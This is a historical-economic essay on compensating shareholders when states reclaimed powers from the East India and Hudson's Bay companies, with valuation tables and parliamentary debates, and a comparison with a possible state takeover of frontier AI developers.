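# Compensating private owners when the state takes over powers they hold: chartered companies and frontier AI developers

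## What is a state paying for when it takes back a power held by a private company?

A chartered company was created by a formal grant from a state, which gave it the exclusive right to a particular trade and often the right to govern territory, collect taxes or keep armed forces. From the sixteenth century on, European governments used such companies to extend trade and settlement overseas without bearing the whole cost. Investors put up the capital, and the crown supplied powers that normally belong only to a state. Such a power is a sovereign capability when a private body holds it, whether by grant or in fact.

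States later took most of these powers back and had to decide what the shareholders should get. Britain guaranteed the East India Company's shareholders a dividend from 1833 to 1874. The Hudson's Bay Company surrendered its territory in 1869–1870. In return, it received £300,000 and large grants of fertile land, according to Moore's *The HBC Charter Comes Home* (2026).

The question has come up again for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) proposed turning both companies into public agencies, with research modelled on the national laboratories and computing modelled on a water or power utility. That would be a takeover, meaning any transfer to the state of ownership or lasting control of a company or its main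 assets, with or without payment. A price for a takeover is hard to judge without first knowing what the state is paying for. The old charters help here because they put nearly everything a state might pay for into one document.

### The charter of 1670

On 2 May 1670 Charles II granted a charter to his cousin Prince Rupert and seventeen other men, most of them noblemen, knights and London merchants. They had paid for an expedition to Hudson Bay to look for a passage to the Pacific and a trade in furs and minerals, and had asked the king for encouragement to continue. The charter made them a corporation, the Hudson's Bay Company, with perpetual succession, a common seal and a general court of shareholders in which each £100 of stock carried one vote.

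It also gave the company a monopoly on trade in the seas, rivers and lakes that ships reached through Hudson Strait. Charles bound himself and his heirs not to license anyone else to trade there without the company's consent. An English subject who traded in the region without permission lost his ship and goods, half to the Crown and half to the company.

The same grant included the land. The king named the territory Rupert's Land and made the company its "true and absolute Lords and Proprietors". The grant also covered the fish in its waters and any gold, silver or gems beneath the soil, and the company was to hold all of it "for ever". The rent was two elks and two black beavers, due only when the king or one of his successors entered the territory.

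Finally, the company held powers of government. It could make laws and levy fines, appoint governors, and try the people living under it in civil and criminal cases. It could build forts, send out warships, and make peace or war with any people who were not Christians. It could also arrest English subjects who arrived without permission and send them home. Charles kept some limits on these powers. The company's laws had to be reasonable and as close as possible to the laws of England, and he reserved the allegiance and "Sovereign Dominion" due to the Crown. The company therefore governed under the king, which matters to the question of whether the power to govern can be private property at all.

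Much of this existed mainly on paper. For a century and a half, Moore writes, only the fur trade thrived. The company raised no armies, brought in few settlers, and could not stop Indigenous traders from comparing its prices with those of its Montreal rivals. In 1849 a court left Pierre-Guillaume Sayer, a Métis trader at the Red River settlement, unpunished after he openly broke the monopoly. By then the company hardly needed the charter for its trade, since it had absorbed its one important competitor in 1821. But governing was becoming expensive. A growing settlement needed courts, a representative council and some defence against the expanding United States, and Moore judges that the company didn't want that work or have the skills for it.

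The Crown could also take back a company's power to govern a territory without taking over its business. A supplemental charter of 1884, issued to modernise the Hudson's Bay Company's internal rules, states that the company had surrendered "certain rights of government" and other privileges to the Crown in 1869. The corporation carried on, with its shares and its shops. The price of the governing power therefore need not have been the price of the business.

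### Four objects of payment

A payment to the owners of such a company may cover four different things.

Most obviously, the state is paying for the company's physical assets and trade: ships, warehouses, trading posts, unsold goods, and the customers who would keep buying even if the monopoly ended. It is also paying for land and other property held under ordinary title, which can be just as valuable and which the owner could sell to somebody else. Unlike that property, the company's privilege, meaning its exclusive right to trade and its right to tax and govern, exists only because the state granted it. The last component is the shareholders' expectation of future profit, the part of the share price that rests on growth that has not happened yet.

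To see how far these values can diverge, suppose a company's ships and stock would sell for £1 million and its land for £500,000. Its monopoly adds £50,000 a year to its profits, and if interest rates are 5 per cent, the right to £50,000 a year for ever is worth about £1 million (£50,000 ÷ 0.05). Investors value all the shares together at £3.5 million because they expect the trade to grow. A government could offer £1.5 million for the ships, stock and land, £2.5 million if it also pays for the monopoly, or £3.5 million if it pays for the expected growth too. It could defend any of these figures as full payment for what it was taking.

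In practice the four objects overlap. The price of land already reflects expectations about its future, and the land that the Hudson's Bay Company kept was valuable mostly because settlers were expected to want it. Anyone adding up the four objects has to avoid counting the same future profit twice, once in the price of the land and again in the price of the shares.

A power to govern adds to the sum only if it earns money. In the north-west, governing had come to cost the company money, so a state that took over the power relieved the company of an expense. In India, governing was the East India Company's main source of income. Edmund Burke, in *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, put the company's territorial revenue at seven million pounds a year, its army at sixty thousand men and its subjects at thirty million. The two companies had broadly similar legal powers, but their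 shareholders would have had very different reasons to mind losing them.

Canada's 1869 payment to the Hudson's Bay Company ended the company's claim to the land but did not settle the claims of the Indigenous peoples who lived there. Charles II had granted the company only land that no English subject or other Christian prince possessed. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *The Royal Charter for Incorporating the Hudson's Bay Company* notes that this wording disregarded Indigenous sovereignty. The Red River Métis took up arms when they learned that Canada was acquiring the territory without consulting them, and from 1871 Canada had to negotiate treaties with First Nations across land for which it had already paid the company. A state that confuses a company's claim with the land itself may pay too much to the wrong party.

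### Is a privilege property?

Hardly anyone argues that a government may seize a company's ships and warehouses without compensation. The dispute is usually over the privilege, and Burke gave both sides of it in his House of Commons speech supporting a bill that would have taken the government of India away from the East India Company. Opponents objected that the bill attacked "the chartered rights of men" and would damage the national credit.

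Burke conceded, though he didn't have to, that the company's rights were real and that it had "bought" them "for money, for money honestly and fairly paid", several times over. The core of the property view is that the state sold these rights and took the money. Investors then bought shares in reliance on the sale, many of them from earlier shareholders at a price that already included the value of the monopoly. If the state cancels the monopoly without paying, the current shareholders bear the loss, while those who sold at a high price keep their gains. Taking back what it has sold could also damage the state's credit by making investors less willing to buy its future promises.

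But Burke denied that a purchase could settle the matter. He argued that Magna Carta restrained power, whereas the East India charter created power and set up a monopoly. In his view, nobody has a natural right to rule other people or exclude them from a trade. Such rights are artificial and must be used for the benefit of the people they affect, so they are "in the strictest sense a trust". A trustee has to account for what he does, and the trust can end if he departs far enough from its purpose. Parliament, he said, had sold the company its authority but "not our controul", because it had no right to sell its own duties.

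He thought Parliament could revoke the privilege only for serious abuse, however. Before he would "strike off an atom" of the charter, he wanted proof that the matter was important, that the abuse was great and habitual, and that the company in its existing form could not cure it. If the abuse was proved, he argued, the contract was broken and Parliament recovered its rights.

Burke's argument is strong on who may govern but weaker on whether the state must pay. A legislature can be fully entitled to take a power back and still owe something to the people who paid for it. His reasoning comes closest to excusing the state from payment when the company has abused its position, and even then it covers only the privilege, not property such as the company's ships. It does not excuse a government that wants the power back simply because the territory has become useful, as Canada wanted Rupert's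 Land for its expansion to the Pacific. On Burke's own terms, a company that has kept its side of the contract can require the state to do the same.

The value of a privilege also depends a good deal on how long it has left to run. Parliament renewed the East India Company's privileges for fixed terms, while Charles II had given the Hudson's Bay Company its land for ever. The invented monopoly's £50,000 a year is worth about £1 million with no end date, but about £216,000 with five years left. A government unwilling to pay even that can wait for the term to run out, an option it does not have when the privilege is permanent.

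### The vocabulary of a settlement

Once the parties agree on what they are pricing, they must choose how to pay. A few financial terms recur in both the historical and modern cases.

An annuity here is a fixed yearly payment in exchange for an asset, such as £5 a year for each £100 share. Redemption ends an annuity or a stock by paying its holders a capital sum fixed beforehand. A state might, for example, pay £100 once and stop paying the £5. At an interest rate of 5 per cent this is an even exchange, since £5 ÷ 0.05 is £100. If rates fall to 4 per cent, the same £5 a year is worth £125, and a state with the right to redeem at £100 saves £25 per share.

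A payment is also worth less today the later it comes. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, forty annual payments of £5 are worth about £86 today, and £100 paid at the end of the forty years is worth about £14. Doubling that final payment to £200 adds only about £14 to the present value of the package.

Fair market value is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the date of the taking. If that figure is £80 a share, the owner gets £80, even if he paid £120 the year before or the shares would have sold for £300 five years later.

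A party's fallback is what it gets if the two sides reach no agreement. If a company expects a court to award it £60 a share, and the state would otherwise have to spend £100 a share on building a substitute, any price between £60 and £100 leaves both better off than no deal. The price within that range depends on bargaining, and for much of the history of chartered companies, the parties tried to improve their own fallback or worsen the other side's.

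A contingent payment is compensation whose size depends on how the surrendered asset performs later, for example £50 now and another £50 only if the land sells above an agreed price within ten years. It is most useful when paying for the shareholders' expectations, because an optimistic seller and a sceptical buyer can sign the same contract even if they disagree about how the asset will perform.

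### Capabilities that no state granted

Frontier AI developers hold capabilities that governments treat as matters of national security, but they have no charter for them. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directed security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* quotes the order's provision for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in December that the accord AI companies signed with Trump in September is also voluntary.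 If the government decided that these voluntary arrangements were not enough and took over one of these companies, what would it owe the shareholders for a power it had never granted?

*The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 paper, compares the spread of AI laboratories' services into countries that cannot audit or replace them with the East India Company's path from trade to de facto government. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) makes a similar comparison for private space firms. The comparison is fair when it concerns the power these firms may come to hold, but it does not extend to compensation, where the source of the power matters as much as its size.

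Investors in AI developers have, in most respects, a stronger claim to compensation than investors in chartered companies had, because no government granted the developers their power. Of the four things a state might pay for, granted authority is the one it could most plausibly refuse to pay for, and AI developers hold none. A government therefore cannot use Burke's argument that it is only resuming an authority it had lent out, or wait for a charter to lapse. A developer's data centres, trained models, code and contracts are ordinary property, and its right to own them has no built-in expiry date. In the United States, the Constitution requires just compensation for a taking, meaning a government acquisition of private property or a restriction equivalent to one.

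Charles II promised the Hudson's Bay Company that he would license no competitor, but no government has made such a promise to OpenAI or Anthropic, which weakens their investors' case for compensation in one respect. Shareholders have a strong claim to be paid for what the companies own, but the state never guaranteed them a monopoly or freedom from regulation. Any part of the share price that depends on staying ahead of rivals and avoiding regulation reflects only what investors expect. Because there would be no state-granted privilege to value, most of the dispute over price would be about that part.

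## How was the East India Company paid off between 1833 and 1874?

The East India Company's latest term of privileges ended in April 1834. The company had lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813, but it still held a monopoly on trade with China, mostly in tea, and governed about 100 million people in India. In August 1833 Parliament closed the trading business and left the company to govern for another twenty years. The shareholders, known as proprietors, gave up the company's commercial property in exchange for £630,000 a year from Indian revenue. Parliament could redeem this annuity after forty years.

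### Why both sides preferred a compromise

Charles Grant presented the bargain to the Commons on 13 June 1833 as President of the Board of Control, the government body that supervised the company. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he wanted the company to go on governing India but thought that trading made it govern worse. Its subjects assumed that their rulers were still after a profit. The company also had little reason to watch what its governments in India spent, because its dividend came from trade and not from taxes.

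The China trade was no longer a safe source for that dividend. Grant put its profits over the previous fifteen years at £1.3 million in the first five, £830,000 in the next five and £565,000 in the last five. Whether he meant yearly averages or five-year totals, the last figure was less than the £630,000 the dividend cost each year. Private merchants at Canton had more than tripled their trade since 1813.

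Parliament could have let the monopoly lapse, but the company's commercial property was harder to deal with. Grant told the Commons that the company valued it at £19 million, but that any attempt to examine the accounts "would only lead to a protracted and unsatisfactory discussion". The company had both traded and governed, and its trading side had large claims on its governing side for money advanced over the years. Those claims would have had to be settled before the shareholders' property could be separated from the Indian government's.

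Grant's solution was to take everything and promise the proprietors the same dividend they had received for the past forty years. Nobody had to put a separate price on the tea in the warehouses, the monopoly or the right to govern. This made agreement much easier, but it based the yearly payment on what the owners were used to receiving rather than on what they provided to India.

The company had an alternative to the government's plan. Randle Jackson, a proprietor, argued at a shareholders' meeting in April that a statute of William III gave it a permanent right to trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, with or without a monopoly. The Spectator reported his view that even a dividend of 7 or 8 per cent from open competition would be better than risking everything on the plan. Another proprietor compared the offer to the demands of Algerian pirates. Others, including a Captain Gowan, thought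 £630,000 a year a very good price.

According to Hansard, Lord Ellenborough, who had supervised Indian affairs in the previous government, told the Lords that the company had made that government much the same proposal. If he was right, the company's leaders were less confident than Jackson that it could compete without a monopoly, and the government had less need to be generous than the April speeches suggested.

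### What the proprietors asked for

*Changes of 1833*, a chapter from a history consistently favourable to the company, recounts the negotiation using the published letters. The directors presented the letters to the proprietors on 25 March. In a seven-day debate that began on 15 April, Sir John Malcolm, a former governor of Bombay, proposed accepting the bargain with changes, and a very large majority supported him in a ballot. The table compares his main requests with the ministers' answers, as reported in *Changes of 1833*.

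| What the proprietors asked for | What ministers answered |
|---|---|
| A security fund large enough to grow into the whole redemption sum in forty years | Set the fund at £2 million and refused to go higher |
| Use of the fund to back the yearly dividend as well as the final payment | Agreed, and allowed borrowing against the fund if necessary |
| The government of India for at least twenty years | Agreed to twenty years |
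| A right to demand redemption if the company lost the government at or after the end of that term | Agreed, on three years' notice |
| A right to go back into trade | Agreed |
| Enough control of the commercial assets to settle debts and provide for staff | Agreed, subject to the Board of Control |
| A way to make serious disputes with the Board of Control public | Refused |

A minority wanted a different kind of security. Jackson moved that the proprietors should be free to invest their own property in British public funds and live on the interest, so that India would not have to pay the annuity. He later replaced that motion with another, and the meeting rejected his amendment by 100 votes to 32, according to The Spectator.

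After the ballot, the directors pressed ministers again on the size of the fund and on publicity. The figure of £2 million had been raised before the length of the annuity was fixed, and they calculated that a forty-year annuity required a starting fund of about £3 million. They also wanted a rule that their formal protests against the Board's orders should go before Parliament, and explained that they weren't asking for a court of appeal. Ministers turned down both requests. The chairman and his deputy wanted to hold out, but most of the directors recommended giving way, and the proprietors agreed on 10 June. Grant presented the bargain to the Commons three days later.

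Few MPs took an interest. Thomas Macaulay complained that fewer had turned up to hear Grant than usually attended a debate on a turnpike road. MPs did argue over the twenty-year term on 12 July, however. Joseph Hume wanted Parliament to have the power to end or change the company's government after ten years. According to Hansard, Grant replied that the company now depended on Indian revenue and would therefore govern carefully if given enough time. Lyall, a director, said he would not advise the proprietors to hand over all their assets without a long term in government.

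Hume's amendment failed. Grant's argument for the longer term was only partly convincing, because an owner who lives on tax revenue has a reason to protect that revenue, which does not always mean governing in the taxpayers' interest. The twenty-year term was also part of the shareholders' compensation, since it left their own company in charge of the treasury that paid their dividend.

The Act received royal assent on 28 August 1833, the same day as the Act that compensated slave owners. Its long title describes it as an Act "for effecting an Arrangement with the East India Company". Parliament has since repealed nearly all of it, and the rest is now called the *Saint Helena Act 1833*.

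### The annuity and its security fund

The company had £6 million of stock, and each £100 of it now paid a fixed dividend of £10 10s. a year (10.5 per cent), for a total of £630,000 a year. After forty years Parliament could redeem the dividend at £100 for every £5 5s. paid annually. That was £200 for each £100 of stock, or £12 million in total, so the dividend was a yield of 5.25 per cent on the redemption price. If Parliament redeemed it at the earliest date, the proprietors would receive £25.2 million in dividends and £12 million in redemption money, or £37.2 million altogether.

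The annuity's safety depended on who was liable for paying it. Sir Robert Peel interrupted Grant to ask whether Britain would be answerable for the payment, and Grant said it would not. The annuity would be paid entirely from India's revenue, which had fallen short of spending in recent years. Grant expected a surplus of about £150,000 in 1834. Ellenborough, using official estimates and the company's own, expected the new arrangements to produce a deficit of about £500,000 a year.

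The security fund addressed this worry. The government would take £2 million from the surrendered assets, let it earn interest for forty years, and use it towards the redemption. (Hansard's report of Grant's speech gives the fund as £12 million, but that was the sum it was meant to help pay off.) In a bad year the company could also borrow against the fund to keep up the dividend.

The £2 million fund was never likely to grow to the £12 million redemption price in forty years. It would have had to earn about 4.6 per cent a year, compounded, but the Marquess of Lansdowne, who presented the government's plan to the Lords, assumed 3.5 per cent. At that rate £2 million grows to about £7.9 million, which is £4.1 million short. The £3 million that the directors asked for would have grown to about £11.9 million, almost the full redemption price.

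The proprietors were entitled to £200 for each £100 of stock whatever the fund held, so the refusal would have hurt them only if the Indian government of the day had been unable to make up the shortfall. Because of the refusal, India kept the use of £1 million in 1834 but had to find a much larger sum in 1874.

### Why the transfer of 1858 left the dividend alone

The company's twenty-year term ended in 1854, and Parliament let it continue without setting a new end date. In 1858, after the previous year's rebellion, the Crown took over the government of India. The shareholders had already sold their interest in the territory, so Parliament did not have to buy it from them. The preamble to the UK Parliament's *An Act for the better Government of India* (1858) describes the company as holding the territories and its property in trust for the Queen.

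Since 1834 the dividend had been a fixed charge on Indian revenue. It did not depend on how well the company governed or on who collected the taxes, so taking away the company's power to govern did not reduce the proprietors' income. If Parliament had cancelled the dividend at the same time, it would have been refusing to pay for commercial property that the government had taken over and put to use a generation earlier.

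Parliament could not buy the proprietors out cheaply either. According to a report of the time in Dickens Journals Online, the minister in charge of Indian affairs reminded the Commons in 1852 that Parliament had promised not to redeem the stock until 1874, in return for the company's "immense sacrifice". He was moving for a committee on the working of the 1833 Act.

The proprietors, however, could give three years' notice and demand £200 for each £100 of stock once the Company had lost the government of India. They had good reason not to. In 1858 a holder could expect £10 10s. a year for sixteen more years, and then £200, for each £100 of stock. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, those payments were worth about £229, and they were worth more than £200 at any rate below 5.25 per cent. India was still paying the full annual dividend of £630,000 in 1873.

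The option would have been valuable if interest rates had risen sharply. It gave the proprietors weaker protection against the danger that had worried them in 1833, which was that the Indian revenue would fail. At 3.5 per cent interest, the fund would have held about £4.6 million in 1858, while redemption would have required £12 million. The rest would have had to come from the same Indian government whose ability to pay was in doubt.

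### Redemption in 1874

Parliament began to end the annuity almost as soon as the settlement allowed. The 1833 Act required twelve months' notice, and on 26 March 1873, according to Hansard, the Commons ordered the Speaker to notify the company that Parliament would redeem the dividend on 30 April 1874.

By then the fund held "£7,500,000 or thereabouts", according to a speech on 28 April by Mountstuart Grant Duff, the junior minister for India (Hansard). It had grown by about 3.4 per cent a year since 1834, very close to the rate Lansdowne had assumed. The fund was about £4.5 million short, and the government proposed to borrow this at 4 per cent on the credit of Indian revenue, as part of a loan of £8 million. At the same rate of growth, a fund that started at £3 million would have reached about £11.2 million, leaving a gap of under £1 million.

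Grant Duff told the Commons that redemption would save the people of India £450,000 a year, because £180,000 of interest on the new loan would replace the £630,000 dividend. His sum is correct, but most of the saving came from spending the fund. If India had borrowed the entire £12 million at 4 per cent, it would have paid £480,000 a year in interest and saved £150,000. That £150,000 was India's gain from the redemption price fixed in 1833. At 4 per cent, a perpetual annuity of £630,000 would have been worth £15.75 million, and Parliament had the right to cancel it for £12 million.

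Henry Fawcett, the MP for Brighton, objected to the loan. He said the Indian government already had £23 million in cash, and that the bill did not state what the new money was for or stop ministers from spending it on ordinary expenses. Grant Duff answered that £1 million would replace older, more expensive debt and that £2.5 million was a reserve. The House sided with Grant Duff by 88 votes to 46.

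The proprietors had a narrower complaint, that the redemption bill transferred the security fund to the Secretary of State for India immediately, a year before they were due to be paid. Until they were paid, the fund was their only protection apart from India's promise, so they had some reason to want it left where it was. According to Hansard, Grant Duff told the Commons on 21 April that an amendment had already essentially dealt with the main objection.

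The company nevertheless petitioned the Lords to hear its lawyers against the bill. The Duke of Argyll, the Secretary of State for India, offered to send the bill to a select committee, although he thought the company had no right to a hearing because it had stopped being a commercial body forty years before. Hansard records him calling the company "the shadow of a shade" and saying he could not see why anyone was surprised by a redemption that the 1833 Act had announced. He was right on the last point, since anyone who bought the stock after 1833 could read the date and price of its redemption in the Act.

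UK Parliament's *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* became law on 15 May. It stopped the dividend on 30 April 1874 and let the Secretary of State offer the proprietors other securities in place of cash. His offer of 3 January 1874, printed in The Edinburgh Gazette, gave them three choices for each £100 of stock:

- £220 of Reduced 3 per cent annuities, a British government stock, paying £6 12s. a year.
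- £200 of India 4 per cent stock, paying £8 a year and redeemable from October 1888.
- £200 in cash at the Bank of England on 30 April.

Each choice gave the holder a lower income than the old £10 10s., unless the holder took cash and found a better investment for it. The government capped the annuities at £3 million and the India stock at £2 million, so the owners of at most about £2.4 million of the company's £6 million of stock could exchange it for either. The owners of the rest had to take cash, which came to at least £7.3 million.

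Proprietors took up the India stock quickly. The catalogue entry for the British Library's *East India Company* describes an India Office file listing proprietors who applied after the full amount had gone. The office accepted no applications after 13 January, ten days after the offer. In 1833 many proprietors had doubted whether Indian revenue could support their dividend, but by 1874 their successors were competing for a stock that paid less and depended on the same revenue. The company was dissolved by law on 1 June 1874.

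### Did India pay for the company's exit?

Sir Charles Forbes, a proprietor, objected to the annuity at the April meeting in 1833. He said the people of England would rightly refuse to pay taxes for the government of India, and asked why the people of India should "be taxed to pay the dividends of English Proprietors". Ellenborough made a similar point in the Lords. Until then the company had paid its dividend from trade, and the profits had even eased the burden on the Indian revenue. Now, he said, the shareholders would look like "mortgagees in possession", lenders who have taken over a property and live on its income.

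Around 1900, the Indian economic historian Romesh Chunder Dutt was still making the complaint that Indian taxpayers had bought out the people who conquered them. He included it in a larger argument, associated above all with Dadabhai Naoroji, that British rule drained India's wealth to Britain.

Defenders of the settlement replied that India was getting property in return. When Daniel O'Connell told the Commons that "no valuable consideration was given", Cutlar Fergusson reminded him of the large property the company was handing over. The government could use that property to pay off Indian debt and save the interest. If the saving was at least as large as the annuity, the Indian taxpayer lost nothing.

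Lansdowne tried to show this with figures. The company claimed assets of £21.6 million, plus £8.6 million in old claims against the Indian government. He set the old claims aside and reduced the rest to what he thought it would fetch.

| Lansdowne's account, July 1833 | £ |
|---|---|
| Commercial assets at reduced values | 12,970,036 |
| Debt owed by the Indian government to the company's commercial side | 4,811,000 |
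| Total | 17,781,000 |
| Less discount for the delay in realising the assets | 420,000 |
| Less security fund | 2,000,000 |
| Less compensation to people who lost by the change | 800,000 |
| Remainder | 14,561,000 |
| Yearly interest on the remainder at 5 per cent | 728,077 |
| Yearly dividend and interest on the company's bonds | 718,000 |

The assets therefore covered the annuity with about £10,000 a year to spare, or £71,000 when Lansdowne added the interest on the security fund.

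This account is weakest on the debt of £4.8 million, which the company as ruler of India owed to itself as merchant. Cancelling the debt was worth as much to India as cash if the debt was genuine, but worth nothing if it was only a product of how the company had divided its accounts.

Whether India came out ahead depends on whether the debt is counted. At 5 per cent interest, all the payments that India took on (forty years of dividends, £12 million at the end, and the interest on the company's bonds) were worth about £14.3 million in 1834. Lansdowne's assets, after the discount and compensation, came to about £16.6 million with the debt and £11.8 million without it. India was therefore ahead by about £2.3 million if the debt is counted, and behind by about £2.5 million if it is not.

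Even the favourable result depended on the company's goods and securities selling for roughly what Lansdowne expected. A shortfall of less than a fifth would have wiped out India's gain. Ellenborough warned that private merchants would rush into the tea trade and drive down the value of the company's stocks. The proprietors could complain that Lansdowne gave them nothing for £8.6 million of older claims, even though these rested on the same kind of bookkeeping as the debt he accepted.

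Ellenborough did the sum differently and found a loss. He calculated that the assets would pay off enough Indian debt to save £467,000 a year, leaving £163,000 of the annuity uncovered. However, his table shows a further £3.9 million that he left out of this calculation, part of it in hand in 1837 and the rest due back from India the following year. Interest at 5 per cent on that sum would have covered the £163,000, although the company needed much of the money to keep up its advance payments in London.

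Jackson's plan to invest the property in British funds would have spared India the expense, but it would probably have cost the shareholders part of their dividend. At 3.5 per cent, the full dividend of £630,000 a year required £18 million. The company valued its property at £21.6 million, which was enough, but Lansdowne's valuation fell short even before he deducted compensation. In India, the same money could pay off debt that carried 5 per cent interest, so the shareholders could keep their full dividend without India necessarily losing by it.

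The figures support a limited objection about who carried the risk, but not the broader claim that India paid £630,000 a year for nothing. Lansdowne expected the end of the monopoly to bring British manufacturers more trade and British households cheaper tea, yet the British Treasury guaranteed none of the annuity. If the assets sold badly or the Indian budget failed, Indian taxpayers, who had not been consulted, had to make up the difference.

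A valuation made in 1833 cannot fully answer Dutt and Naoroji, because it assumes that the property was the company's to sell. If conquest and Indian taxes had helped build the company's wealth, India was paying for assets that had partly come from India, and even a fair market price would not have made that just.

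## How was the Hudson's Bay Company paid for Rupert's Land?

In 1869 the Hudson's Bay Company agreed to give up Rupert's Land for £300,000 in cash and a share of the farmland, which it did not finish selling until about 1961. The two sides could not value the land from the company's dividend, which came from furs, and the prairies had no land market. The closest guide to a price was the sum that London financiers had paid for the whole company in 1863. By contrast, when British ministers set the East India annuity in 1833, they could base it on a dividend that shareholders had drawn for forty years.

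### The flotation of 1863

Edward Watkin, an English railway promoter, wanted to build a telegraph line and eventually a railway across British North America to the Pacific, which meant crossing the company's territory. The Duke of Newcastle, the Colonial Secretary, supported him, but the company's governor, Berens, said, "If these gentlemen are so patriotic, why don't they buy us out." They did so for the £1.5 million he asked, as Tough recounts in *Financializing a Junk Charter?* (2018).

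The buyer was the International Financial Society, an investment bank founded that May. It bought stock with a face value of £500,000, paying £300 for each £100 share. By a later Canadian estimate, the stock had been worth about £1.1 million on the market. The society then reissued it at £2 million and promised in the prospectus to open the southern part of the territory to European settlers. The Hudson's Bay Company had 268 shareholders in 1856 and nearly 1,500 by 1866, and the new shareholders had bought mainly for the land.

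The society made much less than the £500,000 difference, according to Philip Cottrell, who worked through its records. It put £200,000 into the company as new capital for roads and a telegraph, and paid the costs of the reissue and its partners' shares of the profit. Cottrell put the remainder at £121,233. (The deductions that Tough lists from Cottrell's account would leave £141,233, so at least one of the printed figures is wrong.) Watkin and his associate Robert Potter received £72,400, and the French bank Crédit Mobilier £51,567. Including these sums, the promoters as a group made roughly £250,000, about half of what the company's historian E. E. Rich had earlier described as an easy profit for the society.

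In the flotation, the new shareholders had paid £2 million for a company whose assets apart from Rupert's Land came to just under £1.4 million, by its own valuation of 1863. The land had to be worth about £600,000 for them to break even. They hoped for far more, and Tough puts their expectation at about £5 million.

The shareholders were unwilling to spend money on settlement. In 1866 the company's governor, Sir Edmund Head, explained that the British government would set up a Crown colony only on terms that would take nearly all the company's land, and that the company would make no early profit if it governed the settlers itself. The directors then asked the shareholders whether to start colonising anyway. Holders of £1,078,840 of stock voted against and holders of £106,160 voted in favour. After that vote, a sale to the state was the most likely way for the shareholders to get their money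 out of the land.

### Three parties and no agreed price

Before the flotation, the company had set a much lower value on its claim. In 1857 Edward Ellice, one of its most senior figures, told a Commons committee that Canada should have any land it needed for settlement, and that the company would accept less in compensation for disputed land than a lawsuit over it would cost. William Gladstone, who would be prime minister by 1869, proposed to the same committee that the land fit for settlement be withdrawn from the company's jurisdiction, but his motion failed on the chairman's casting vote.

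The company asked for much more once it had new owners. The table lists its demands as Canada's negotiators later described them.

| Date | Who named the terms | Terms for the surrender |
|---|---|---|
| 1864 | The company | £1 million, first from land sales and mines and later in cash, with large reserves of land |
| 1864 | Newcastle | At most £250,000, payable out of future land sales and gold revenue |
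| December 1868 | The Duke of Buckingham, Colonial Secretary | A quarter of land and mining receipts, up to £1 million, with some land |
| February 1869 | Canada's negotiators | At most £106,431 |
| March 1869 | Lord Granville, Colonial Secretary | £300,000 in cash and a share of the farmland |

Canada did not want to negotiate with the company. In December 1867, a few months after Confederation, its Parliament asked the Queen to transfer the territory at once and let the courts decide afterwards what the company owned. This would have suited Canada well, because the company would have had to prove its title after losing possession, probably in Canadian courts.

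The British government's lawyers thought the charter was an obstacle to transferring the territory to Canada, so the British Parliament passed the Rupert's Land Act in July 1868. Privy Council (UK)'s *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory Order* (1870) sets out how the Act worked. The company could surrender its rights on terms agreed with the Queen, but she could accept the surrender only after Canada's Parliament had approved the terms for admitting the territory. The Act referred to rights "granted or purported to be granted", so it did not concede that the charter was valid. But it gave the company a veto, and therefore something to sell. Britain made Canada bargain with the company, and the Act barred the parties from charging any of the cost to the British Treasury.

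Two Canadian ministers, George-Étienne Cartier and William McDougall, went to London in October 1868. While they were there, a Canadian government crew started building a road from Lake of the Woods towards the Red River Settlement. The company complained of trespass. The ministers replied that locusts had destroyed the settlement's crops and that the work was famine relief, which was true but incomplete. They added that the company had no more right to the land there than a squatter.

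In February 1869 the ministers developed that argument in a letter to the Colonial Office. The charter excluded land that another Christian prince's subjects already held, and the French had claimed the region before 1670 and had traded across the prairies long before the company built posts there. On this reading, the charter covered the cold country around Hudson Bay but almost none of the land worth farming. The ministers compared the company to an "artful, stubborn, wealthy, and influential" trespasser whom a landowner might pay to leave to avoid the nuisance of a lawsuit.

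They then tried to calculate what the nuisance was worth, using the price from the flotation:

| Canada's calculation | £ |
|---|---|
| Price the International Financial Society paid for the company in 1863 | 1,500,000 |
| Less the company's other assets, by its own valuation of 1863 | 1,393,569 |
| Remainder, taken as the price of the territory | 106,431 |

The method is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on its two inputs. If the ministers had started from the £2 million at which the society reissued the stock, the same subtraction would have given £606,431. The valuation of the other assets came from people who were trying to sell shares and had reason to set it high. If those assets were really worth 10 per cent less, the territory's share of the £1.5 million price more than doubles, to about £246,000.

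The ministers also spread Newcastle's £250,000 evenly over fifty years and calculated that, at 5 per cent interest, the payments of £5,000 a year were worth about £91,000 in cash. They noted too that the company's shares now had a market value of only £1.35 million, which was £43,569 less than its assets without the territory. Investors had probably marked down the furs and trading posts, or given up expecting a quick payment for the land, rather than decided that the territory was worth less than nothing.

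According to Tough, Canada at this stage offered a single payment of £100,000. Sir Stafford Northcote, the company's governor since that winter, answered that the company had held the territory for two centuries and that many legal opinions supported its title. He said that Canada could go to court if it doubted this, but had so far shown no wish to. He had also pointed to land just across the border in Minnesota that sold for £1 an acre. The Canadians replied that such land lay near towns or railways, and that settlers could get wild land in the western states for free.

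### Granville's terms

Lord Granville, who became Colonial Secretary in December 1868, at first declined to suggest a price because he thought Canada and the company should settle it between themselves. By March 1869 they had made no progress, and on the 9th he sent them a set of terms to accept or reject as a whole. Tough writes that Granville threatened, if either side refused, to have the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the highest court for colonial cases, examine the rights of the Crown and the company.

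The main terms, as Privy Council (UK) records them, were these:

- Canada would pay the company £300,000 when it received the territory.
- The company could select blocks of land next to its trading posts, up to 50,000 acres in all.
- For fifty years it could claim one-twentieth of any land set out for settlement in the Fertile Belt, the farming country between the United States border, the Rocky Mountains, the North Saskatchewan River and Lake Winnipeg.
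- It could carry on its trade, and Canada would put no exceptional tax on its land, trade or employees.

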